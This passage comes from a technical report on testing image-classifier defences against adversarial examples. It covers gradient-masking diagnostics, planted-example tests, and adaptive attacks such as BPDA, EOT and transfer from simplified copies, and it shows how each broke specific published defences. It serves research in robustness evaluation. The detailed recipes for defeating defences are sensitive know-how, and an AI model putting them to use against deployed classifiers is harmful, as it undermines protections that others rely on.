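Their counterexample is a defence by Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how strong the noise should be. It shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained versions of it on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten-step PGD, first in the ordinary way and then with each gradient averaged over 25 random draws. These are the results for one version at a budget of 4/255:

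| Test | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.12% | 82.02% |
| FGSM | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| PGD | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| PGD, averaged gradients | same as PGD | 44.50% |

The noise reduced robustness by more than 6 points, although it had seemed to add nearly 10. The same happened, to varying degrees, in all 16 noisy networks, including six transformers. The remaining robustness came from the adversarial training.

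The checklist misses this because each sign depends on one attack doing surprisingly well or badly compared with another. Noise weakens every gradient attack somewhat but leaves them in the expected order, so PGD still beats FGSM. The evidence that the defence passes all five checks comes from its designers, and Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the whole checklist on their own networks. They recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the list, but accept that it won't cover every case.

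### Testing the gradient itself

A quick check is to compare the gradient with a slope measured directly. The evaluator picks a random direction $v$ of length 1, moves the image a small distance $\eta$ each way, and compares

$$v^\top \nabla_x L(x, y) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{L(x + \eta v,\, y) - L(x - \eta v,\, y)}{2\eta}$$

The defence that rounds up to multiples of 0.1 has a gradient of zero at a colour value of 0.48. With $\eta = 0.05$, the two test values are 0.53 and 0.43, which round up to 0.6 and 0.5. The measured slope is therefore not zero, and the mismatch with the gradient reveals the problem. With $\eta = 0.01$, both test values round up to 0.5, so the measured slope is also zero and the problem goes undetected. Trying several distances is therefore worthwhile. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, uses 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, with ten random directions per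 image. For a random defence, both sides of the comparison must use the same random draws.

*DRIFT* found only small mismatches and concluded that its gradients were not masked, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. Agreement shows that the gradient is correct close to the image, but an attack that follows a correct gradient can still fail to find an adversarial example. After catastrophic overfitting, for instance, the loss rises at first in the direction of the gradient, then falls again.

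Another test replaces part of the gradient with random noise and runs the attack again. *Keep It Real* did this with one compression-based defence and found that the attack worked about as well as before. The real gradient had been giving the attack no useful information, so the attack's failure was only weak evidence of robustness.

Robustness scores computed from gradients don't solve the problem. CLEVER, for example, estimates how large a change an attacker needs by measuring gradients at random points near the image. Goodfellow points out that a staircase function makes almost all of these gradients zero, so CLEVER would rate a fragile network as highly robust.

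### Plotting a slice of the loss surface

Plotting the loss around an image $x$ can show why an attack is failing. The evaluator plots the loss at $x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$ as a surface over a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two directions in the space of images. The first, $d_1$, should point towards a known adversarial example, or towards the attack's end point if there is none. The second, $d_2$, is a random direction at right angles to $d_1$. A 41 by 41 grid takes 1,681 forward passes and no gradient computations.

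Zhang and colleagues plotted three versions of such a slice for the classifier that pools predictions from noisy copies of an image:

- With the defence running normally, the surface was a mass of spikes.
- With the same random draws at every point, it was much smoother, but still had a large dip in which an attack could get stuck.
- With the loss averaged over many draws, the overall shape was clear and only small spikes remained.

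Randomness was therefore the main obstacle, and averaging would remove most of it. The dip in the second plot suggested another problem, which turned out to be that the rule for combining predictions also masked the gradient.

Gomes made a simpler plot of the loss along a straight line in the direction of the gradient. The loss climbed quickly and stayed high in an undefended network, and rose slowly in a network with sound adversarial training. In the masked networks, it rose sharply very close to the image and then dropped. An attack that follows the gradient there moves toward the nearby peak and misses higher losses elsewhere.

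A slice covers only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space of a CIFAR-10 image, so a smooth slice is weak evidence that the whole surface is smooth. Plots for about ten images, including some on which the attack failed, are more informative than a single plot that happens to look smooth.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Looking at plots takes time and judgement. Pintor and colleagues developed automated tests for six common attack failures and matched each failure with a remedy. Two of the tests, described earlier in this report, detect attacks that discard a successful result and attacks that stop too early.

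| Failure | How the program detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty step when computing gradients (BPDA) |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the image | Average over random draws or nearby points (EOT) |
| Silent success | The last point is classified correctly, but an earlier one was not | Return the best point |
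| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Failure without a limit | An attack with no budget still fails | Change the loss |

To measure instability, the program draws $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image. With $L_0$ for the loss at the image and $L_i$ for the loss at the $i$th point, it computes

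$$V(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

If the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs from that by 0.08 on average, $V$ is 0.16, which is above the threshold of 0.10. $V$ averaged 0.0006 for an adversarially trained network, 0.02 for an ordinary one, and 1.0 for a defence that transforms its input at random. It averaged 0.41 for k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and has a jagged loss surface.

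The evaluator first checks for unavailable gradients and unstable losses on about ten images and fixes any problem, because tuning an attack is pointless if its gradients are useless. The evaluator then runs the full attack and checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these explains it, the last step is to attack about ten images with no limit on the perturbation size.

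Pintor and colleagues followed this procedure on seven defences, with 100 test images each. Defensive distillation, which trains a network to be extremely confident, fell from 95% robust accuracy to 1% when the attack used the logits instead of the softmax probabilities. K-Winners-Take-All fell from 67% to 9% when the attack averaged over 2,000 nearby points, kept its best result and ran for longer. The original evaluation of a defence based on JPEG compression tested the full system on images made by attacking the network without the compression. Including the compression in the attack lowered robust accuracy from 74% to 1%. An ordinary adversarially trained network triggered none of the indicators and kept its 48% robust accuracy.

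The unlimited attack also shows when the loss is a poor choice. On one detector, Auto-PGD left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy but 68% with the DLR loss, and the DLR version failed on most test images even without a limit.

This last indicator can raise false alarms. It flagged all six published defences that Pintor and colleagues took from RobustBench and elsewhere, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. Gomes tested three of the same defences, and ordinary PGD without a limit fooled all three on every image. The alarms for those three therefore seem to come from how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit. Such an alarm is a reason to try another attack, but is not in itself evidence that the robustness is false.

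### Planting an adversarial example

All the tests so far look for signs that an attack has failed. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead alter the defence so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one.

For each image, the test works like this:

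1. Draw 999 random points inside the allowed region, and one point at a corner of it.
2. Run the image and all these points through the network, stopping before the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two outputs. It must put the corner point in one class and everything else, including the original image, in the other. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the new classifier from the original image.

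The corner point is a planted adversarial example, so a competent attack should succeed. The earlier layers are unchanged, so any masking they cause remains. The program also rescales the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because very large or small logits can by themselves make an attack fail. Zimmermann and colleagues say an attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

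Passing the test means little if random sampling finds the planted class nearly as often as the attack does, so the test must be hard enough to separate the two. Using more points in step 1 makes it harder, as does moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted point. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that success rate, it fails the test. If it does, random sampling should do much worse on the same version.

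They applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were all too weak, and 11 of those evaluations failed it. In one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because the batch normalisation layers were still in training mode, an error described earlier. With that fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's measured robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

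Defences that include a detector need two versions of the test. In one, the planted example gets past the detector. In the other, the attack must find an example that the detector catches, which an attack that ignores the detector isn't designed to do. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

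The two evaluations that wrongly passed show where the test is weak. One used a sound attack but pushed each image away from the class the network had predicted rather than its true class, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this error because the altered classifier is always right about the original image. In the other evaluation, of Feature Scatter, random sampling found the planted class more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder. Doubling the budget is a much cruder check, but it gave a clearer warning for that defence.

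An attack that fails the test can also still break a defence. Four of the improved attacks did so while scoring below 95%, so even stronger attacks may exist. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the original evaluation of their noisy multi-resolution classifier, and the evaluation passed for only 60% of the images. That result alone showed that the claimed robustness needed to be tested with a better attack.

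The test is simplest for networks whose last layer is linear, which includes most image classifiers. Designers of other classifiers have to build their own version of the test, with the same kind of final step as their classifier. This may be very hard for classifiers that choose a class by comparing likelihoods from generative models.

### Gradients that make sense to people

Some designers also cite the appearance of the gradients as evidence. When an attacker changes an image to raise the score for "cat", the change usually looks like noise on an ordinary network but has recognisable cat features on an adversarially trained one. Researchers call gradients that produce such features "perceptually aligned".

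Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found human-looking gradients in networks made robust by a different method, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This supports the idea that robust classifiers in general have such gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks directly to have these gradients, and found that measured robustness went up.

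A network can have such gradients without being robust. Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier that could turn a blank image into a recognisable cat, which its designers took as a sign of robustness. The attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%. An earlier defence called ME-Net also had interpretable gradients and little robustness. Producing these pictures takes large changes to an image, and an attack may make good progress over such changes even if the gradient misleads it within 8/255. Ganz and colleagues may well have found a useful way to train networks, but inspecting a network's gradients can't replace running an attack on it.

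### From symptom to next step

No single procedure yet covers every kind of defence, as Talluri notes. The table sets out what to try for each symptom.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Rounding, another step with jumps, or extreme confidence | Use a loss that ignores the scale of the logits; if that fails, use BPDA for the faulty step |
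| The loss differs between runs on the same image | Random steps in the defence | Use EOT, with more draws until accuracy stops falling |
| The loss jumps between neighbouring points, even with the random draws fixed | A jagged loss surface | Average gradients over nearby points and take more steps |
| FGSM breaks more images than PGD | Unsuitable steps, or a local maximum near the image | Correct the step size, add restarts, then plot a slice |
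| A transfer attack, Square or random sampling breaks images that PGD missed | Misleading gradients | Remove components one at a time to find the one responsible |
| An attack without a limit fails | A flat region or an unsuitable loss | Change the loss and try ordinary PGD as well as Auto-PGD |
| Doubling the budget hardly lowers accuracy | Misleading gradients close to the image | Run targeted attacks and the full AutoAttack |
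| The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | The attack ignores a component | Include that component in the attack |
| The attack misses planted examples | A weak attack or a coding error | Check that the network is in prediction mode, increase the steps and repeat the test |
| No symptoms, but robustness far above that of similar adversarially trained networks | Masking that these tests miss | Design an attack for this particular defence |

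## Designing an attack for a particular defence

Standard attacks such as AutoAttack use the same procedure against every defence. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020, most designers of new defences ran adaptive attacks before publishing, but their defences still failed when other people attacked them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke or weakened every one, using only well-known techniques. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported on every one they chose.

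Seven of the thirteen defences have easily comparable figures. All seven are for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01 for Ensemble Diversity and about 8/255 for the others.

| Defence | How it works | Designers' robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
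| Error-correcting codes | Trains each network to predict one digit of a code for the class | 57% | under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with randomly chosen others | about 57% | 44% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |

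Three of the other six, a generative classifier and two detectors of adversarial examples, failed on all or nearly all CIFAR-10 images. A vote among networks with different numerical precision still classified 1.5% of images correctly. A defence against attackers who change only a few pixels made no difference. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels with the defence and about 15 without it. The last, a detector for speech recognition, raised the necessary change to the sound wave from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of 65,536.

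Mixup Inference and asymmetrical adversarial training kept the most accuracy, but both rely on adversarially trained networks. The network inside Mixup Inference scores 42.5% without blending, so blending added only slightly more than one percentage point.

### From reading the code to a working attack

The procedure that Tramèr and colleagues followed comes down to five steps.

1. Find the part that carries the defence. This means reading the code as well as the paper. The generative classifier added up four terms to score each class, but only one of them differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%.
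2. State what the attacker must achieve. For an ordinary classifier, any wrong label will do. If there is a detector, the image must also get past it, and if the defence is random, the image should fool it on most draws.
3. Choose a loss whose improvement means progress towards that goal.
4. Start with the simplest attack that could work, and add to it only when it fails. The designers of one detector had tried to evade it with a loss made of four competing terms. Tramèr and colleagues made a confidently misclassified image with PGD, then moved it back along a straight line towards the original until the detector accepted it.
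5. Find out why the attack failed, change one thing and repeat.

The defence with error-correcting codes gives each class a string of zeros and ones, trains a separate network to predict each digit, and picks the class whose string is closest to the predictions. Fooling one network should therefore have little effect on which class is picked.

The designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture plain grey, which reduces accuracy to chance, or 10% with ten classes. The designers took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

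The problem came from the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range 0 to 1. It then took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. Each operation would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors along the way ruined the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the CW margin loss, which reduced accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and kept any adversarial example found during the search, which reduced accuracy below 5%.

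### Choosing a loss that measures progress

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack. A loss can be easy to maximise without being consistent.

In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, the classifier has a detector for each class, picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is low. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1. A change that raises both scores by 2 triples the attack's loss, from 1 to 3, without changing the prediction.

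With $h_i$ for the score of class $i$, the new attack picked a target class $t$ and maximised

$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

until the target was slightly ahead. It then raised $h_t$ alone, so that the classifier would not reject the image. Repeating this for every wrong class lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is worse than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

Attacking a detector often requires a different kind of loss. One of the thirteen defences, The Odds are Odd, adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. It detects images made by PGD because the network tends to classify them with abnormal confidence. It also detects images made by attacks that minimise the change to the image, because these lie so close to a class boundary that noise changes their predicted class.

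Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the list of logits. The altered image then gives much the same logits as a normal picture of the wrong class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the images, depending on its settings. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The designers had tried averaging too, but with the usual PGD loss, so their images were still overconfident. Matching logits like this is harder on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test that combination.

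### BPDA: replacing a step that has no useful gradient

Many defences process the image before classifying it. With $p$ for the processing step, $c$ for the classifier and $u = p(x)$ for the processed image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(c(p(x)), y\big) = J_p(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L\big(c(u), y\big)$$

Here $J_p$ is the matrix of derivatives of each output of $p$ with respect to each input. If $p$ rounds its input, these derivatives are all zero, so the whole gradient is zero too, even when the classifier's part is informative.

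BPDA keeps the real $p$ when running the defence forwards. When computing the gradient, it replaces $J_p$ with the slopes of a smooth function $g$ that behaves roughly like $p$. If $p$ returns an image close to its input, the simplest choice is $g(x) = x$, and then

$$\nabla_x L\big(c(p(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(c(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = p(x)}$$

The defence that rounds colour values up to the next multiple of 0.1 turns 0.48 into 0.5. Suppose the loss has a slope of 3 with respect to the rounded value there. The true gradient with respect to the original value is zero, so PGD doesn't change it. An attack with BPDA uses the slope of 3 instead and raises the original value in steps of 0.01. The loss stays the same at 0.49 and 0.50, but at 0.51 the rounded value jumps to 0.6 and the loss rises by about 0.3.

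The substitute used in BPDA has to follow the overall trend of the step it replaces. Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating BPDA as a way to get gradients through any function, and say it suits functions that are already almost smooth. ME-Net is supposed to reconstruct the original image, so the identity is a natural guess for its substitute. But they found that on CIFAR-10 one version returned roughly the same image it was given, with the pixels still missing.

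### Spiking networks and the wrong substitute

Spiking neural networks show how much the choice of substitute matters. Their units imitate nerve cells. Each one builds up an internal voltage and sends out a 1 (a spike) if the voltage exceeds a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. The output is a step function, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope is undefined. Even ordinary training therefore needs a substitute, which researchers in this field call a surrogate gradient. A common one is

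$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}$$

where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the curve is. A sharp curve is closer to the real step, but it dies away quickly. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 10 increases the slope at the threshold from 1 to 5 and cuts the slope at a distance of 1 from 0.092 to 0.020. These slopes multiply from layer to layer, so the gradient can vanish before it reaches the image.

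Attackers have usually reused the surrogate from training. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead sets $\alpha$ separately for each unit, time step and image, in inverse proportion to the unit's average distance from its threshold during the attack. Units that stay near the threshold get a sharp curve, and those far from it get a wide one that still passes some gradient.

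They tested this on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against standard spiking units and a newer type that processes all its time steps in parallel.

| Attack | Standard units | Parallel units |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, surrogate from training | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| Auto-PGD, adaptive surrogate | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| New step rule, adaptive surrogate | 88.4% | 98.6% |

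On the parallel units, changing only the surrogate cut the share of failed attacks from more than a fifth to under 3%. On the standard units, an evaluator could have achieved most of the gain without the adaptive method by trying several values of $\alpha$. With the new step rule throughout, the attack success rate was 75.1% with the training surrogate, 84.0% with the best single value of $\alpha$ for the curve above, and 88.4% with the adaptive version.

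Wang and colleagues also found that two earlier methods for attacking spiking networks did worse than the training surrogate, although the papers that introduced them had reported the opposite. Those papers compared the methods after ten steps of PGD, too few to show which is stronger in the end. Even with the adaptive surrogate, the attack's success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps, so these networks are probably less robust than the measured rate suggests.

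Undefended spiking networks can look robust for the same reason. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one undefended type resists attacks about as well as several leading defences, and links this to input gradients that are mostly zero. A poor surrogate would also produce such gradients, so the result needs a test with a better surrogate before anyone can attribute the robustness to the networks themselves.

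### EOT: averaging over the defence's random choices

If a defence makes random choices $r$, the attacker wants an image that fools it on average. EOT estimates the gradient of the average loss from $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x), y\big)$$

The attack averages $n$ gradients, takes the sign of the average and makes one step. It uses new random draws for each step. The error in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many gradients.

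Averaging finished adversarial images does little to strengthen an attack. "Mixup Inference" ran PGD several times on the same picture and averaged the results, but each run had been ineffective, so the average was too. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed each gradient through the defence's complete blending procedure, with new images to blend in at every step. Their attack lowered accuracy from about 57% to 44% in fifty steps.

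Random restarts do not replace averaging either. The ME-Net paper had used BPDA with restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues reproduced its 35% accuracy with 200 steps. Averaging gradients over 40 random draws per step lowered accuracy to 15%. On a version of ME-Net with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, although the same kind of network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the likely reason is that training had used too weak an attack.

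k-Winners-Take-All has a jagged loss surface, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging over 20,000 nearby points at each step instead of over random draws. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* lets readers try a smaller version on five images. Plain PGD fools the classifier on none of them, keeping the best point instead of the last fools it on two, and averaging over 300 points fools it on four.

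### Transfer from a simplified copy

Sometimes the easiest approach is to leave out the awkward component altogether. The attacker copies the defence, weights included, and removes or replaces that component to get a simpler classifier $\tilde f$. The attack runs on the copy, and the real defence $f$ classifies the result:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(\tilde f(x + \delta),\, y\big) \qquad \text{then test } f(x + \hat\delta)$$

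BPDA runs the real component forwards at every step, whereas this method ignores it until the final test. The method is much stronger than transfer from a separately trained network. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks of that older kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

The method also works beyond images. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers for graph data, where the attacker adds or removes links. One defence replaces the graph with a compressed approximation, and the gradients through that step are unstable. They replaced the compression step with a simple weighting that favours links likely to survive it, then tested the resulting attack on the intact defence. Accuracy fell as low as 9%. They had picked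 seven defences from 49 papers before running any experiments, and all seven were less robust than reported. Several did worse than an undefended classifier.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed the classifier from earlier sections that pools predictions from several of its own layers. Attacking it requires nearly all of these tools.

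The input stage makes four copies of a CIFAR-10 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds random noise, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, varies the contrast and colour slightly, and enlarges the smaller copies to full size. The network receives all four as a single image with twelve colour values per pixel instead of three. The idea came from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

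Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that when an attack made the last layer of an ordinary network predict the wrong class, most of the earlier layers still held information pointing to the original class. They therefore built the layer ensemble by attaching a small classifier to each layer, so that an attacker has to fool many layers at once.

CrossMax then combines the layers' logits. A plain average would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest. Suppose three layers score an image of a cat like this, and an attack has fooled the third:

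| Layer | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 12 | 0 |

The average scores are 3.7 for cat and 6 for dog, so dog wins. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's row, which leaves (0, −2, −5), (0, −1, −3) and (−10, 0, −12). It then subtracts the highest remaining number in each column from that column. Here this changes only the car column, which becomes −2, 0 and −9. Finally, it takes an intermediate value from each column instead of the average. The released code uses the third-highest score across many layers. With three layers, the middle value is 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for car, so cat wins.

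The same rule obstructs gradients. If an attack raises layer A's dog score from 3 to 3.5, the final dog score stays at −1 because it comes from layer B, so the gradient doesn't reflect the attack's progress. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended part of this effect. They describe a cat-and-mouse game in which the layer that determines the score changes as the attack proceeds, but they thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients.

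Their best CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training combined three such ensembles and kept about 72% accuracy on 128 images under the version of AutoAttack for random defences. For fairness, they ran that version only at the end and did not tune the defence against it. They used the benchmark's default settings, which are not adapted to any particular defence.

Zhang and colleagues designed attacks for this defence using the publicly released code, which gives a somewhat weaker model. They attacked 100 images and averaged the results over ten runs because the classifier's predictions vary. They included images that the classifier got wrong at first, since it might get them right on the next draw.

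| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 27.1 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 7.8 |
| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 21.4 |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 5.1 |
| + further tuning | 11.3% | 16.2 |

Plain PGD probably beat AutoAttack because it took more steps, each with different random noise, so some of the noise cancelled out over the run. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average meant that every layer contributed to every gradient, and it produced the largest drop in accuracy after AutoAttack. EOT then reduced the remaining noise by averaging gradients over several random draws at each step.

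The tuning used up to 400 steps, up to 100 random draws per step, and a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Some of its 16-point gain therefore comes from averaging over random draws (EOT), so the EOT row in the table understates how much averaging mattered. In a separate test on 32 images, accuracy kept falling until the attack used about 100 draws, and more draws did not consistently lower it further.

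With 400 steps and 100 draws per step, this attack takes 40,000 gradient computations per image, about 30 times the average for AutoAttack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the earlier comparison. The 100 images take 4 million computations, and all 10,000 test images would take 400 million, which explains the small sample.

Another team independently started from Auto-PGD and reduced accuracy to 13.8% using the same two main ideas, transfer without CrossMax and 100 draws per step. Accuracy falls to 10.9% if an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds. The agreement suggests that neither result depends on a quirk of one program, though both attacks could miss the same weaknesses.

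In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) disputed the first version of this re-evaluation, which contained a bug. Fort also tested a stronger model than the released one and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with the 13.6% left by Zhang and colleagues' best attack. Both figures are less than half of the 48% in the original paper.

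Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because they change what people see. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience attacked images of a house and the sea, and most people labelled them "road" and "mountain", as the classifier had. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the true label. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own adversarial examples had changes that looked like anything recognisable.

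### How much testing is enough?

Tramèr and colleagues concede that, for a defence without a mathematical guarantee, no list of failed attacks rules out a better one. They add that for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. Resisting old attacks, including adaptive ones written for other defences, is therefore only a sanity check. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely.

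The record of broken defences justifies asking for more evidence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a decade in which researchers evaded ten detectors in one study, seven of nine defences in another and all thirteen in a third. It lists adversarial training among the defences that have held up, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, reduces clean accuracy and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Anyone proposing a different approach should expect readers to assume that it will fail too.

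Designing such an attack usually takes modest effort. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on one of the seven defences they studied and three days for another, though some of the others took a lot of tinkering. They conclude that designers should put reasonable effort into breaking their own defences, and designers have the advantage of already knowing how these work.

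An easy way to check an adaptive attack is to see whether it beats the standard ones. The ME-Net paper tried two adaptive attacks, but both were weaker than PGD with BPDA, so the results revealed little about the defence. The adaptive attack on MeanSparse was also weaker than a standard attack.

Attacking the underlying network without the defence's other components also helps show how much of the robustness comes from the network itself. After reducing ME-Net's accuracy to 15%, Tramèr and colleagues attacked its network alone and could not get accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore came from how the network was trained, and a better way around the pixel deletion could lower accuracy by at most a few more points.

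For asymmetrical adversarial training, they stopped once they had reduced accuracy to 37% for the version with one detector per class. The defence was simple, and there was no obvious reason to expect misleading gradients. The attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes, and doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They also cited the recognisable pictures that the detectors produce, but Ensemble Everything Everywhere has since weakened that argument.

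## Classifiers that mix networks or add output classes

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one leading robust network classifies 75.22% of clean images correctly, while a standard network classifies 91.38% correctly. Two of the hybrid designs introduced earlier are meant to recover some of the difference: mixtures of a robust and a standard network, and classifiers with extra output classes (dummy classes). With either design, an evaluator can easily attack the wrong thing.

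### Blending two sets of probabilities

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine two networks that are already trained. With $g_i$ for the standard network's probability of class $i$ and $h_i$ for the robust network's, the mixture's logits are

$$f_i(x) = \log\big((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the robust network. The logarithm doesn't change which class comes first. It only turns the blend back into logits, which most attack programs expect.

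Mixing the networks' probabilities rather than their logits limits how much one fooled network can change the combined output, because a probability can't exceed 1, while a logit has no fixed upper limit.

Suppose an attacker has completely fooled the standard network, so that it gives the correct class $y$ a probability of 0 and a wrong class $i$ a probability of 1. If the robust network still prefers $y$ by a margin of $m = h_y - h_i$, the correct class leads in the blend by

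$$\alpha m - (1-\alpha)$$

This is positive when

$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$, the threshold is 1/3. If the robust network's margin is 0.5, the correct class leads by 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125, so the mixture classifies the input correctly. At a margin of 0.2, the lead is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, and the mixture misclassifies it. The robust network needs more than half the weight because at $\alpha = 0.5$ the threshold is 1, and a completely fooled standard network determines the mixture's prediction unless the robust network is certain.

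To guarantee the answer, the margin must stay above the threshold for every allowed change to the image. Bai and colleagues show how to calculate a safe distance when there is a proven limit on how fast the robust network's probabilities can change. If each probability changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the margin can shrink by at most $2K$ per unit, and the safe distance is

$$r = \frac{\alpha m - (1-\alpha)}{2\alpha K}$$

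where $m$ is now the margin on the clean image over the closest rival. For $m = 0.8$, $K = 1.6$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, the distance is about 0.15. The robust network alone would be safe up to 0.25, so blending uses up part of the guarantee. Ordinary adversarial training provides no proven limit of this kind, and the evaluator then has to estimate the smallest margin with an attack.

### The worst image for the mixture

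The strongest attack on the robust network may be a weak attack on the mixture. Here are two altered versions of a cat picture, both within the budget, with $\alpha = 0.75$:

| | Robust network | Standard network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | cat 0.45, car 0.40 | cat 1 | cat 0.59, car 0.30 |
| Image B | cat 0.50, dog 0.30 | dog 1 | cat 0.38, dog 0.48 |

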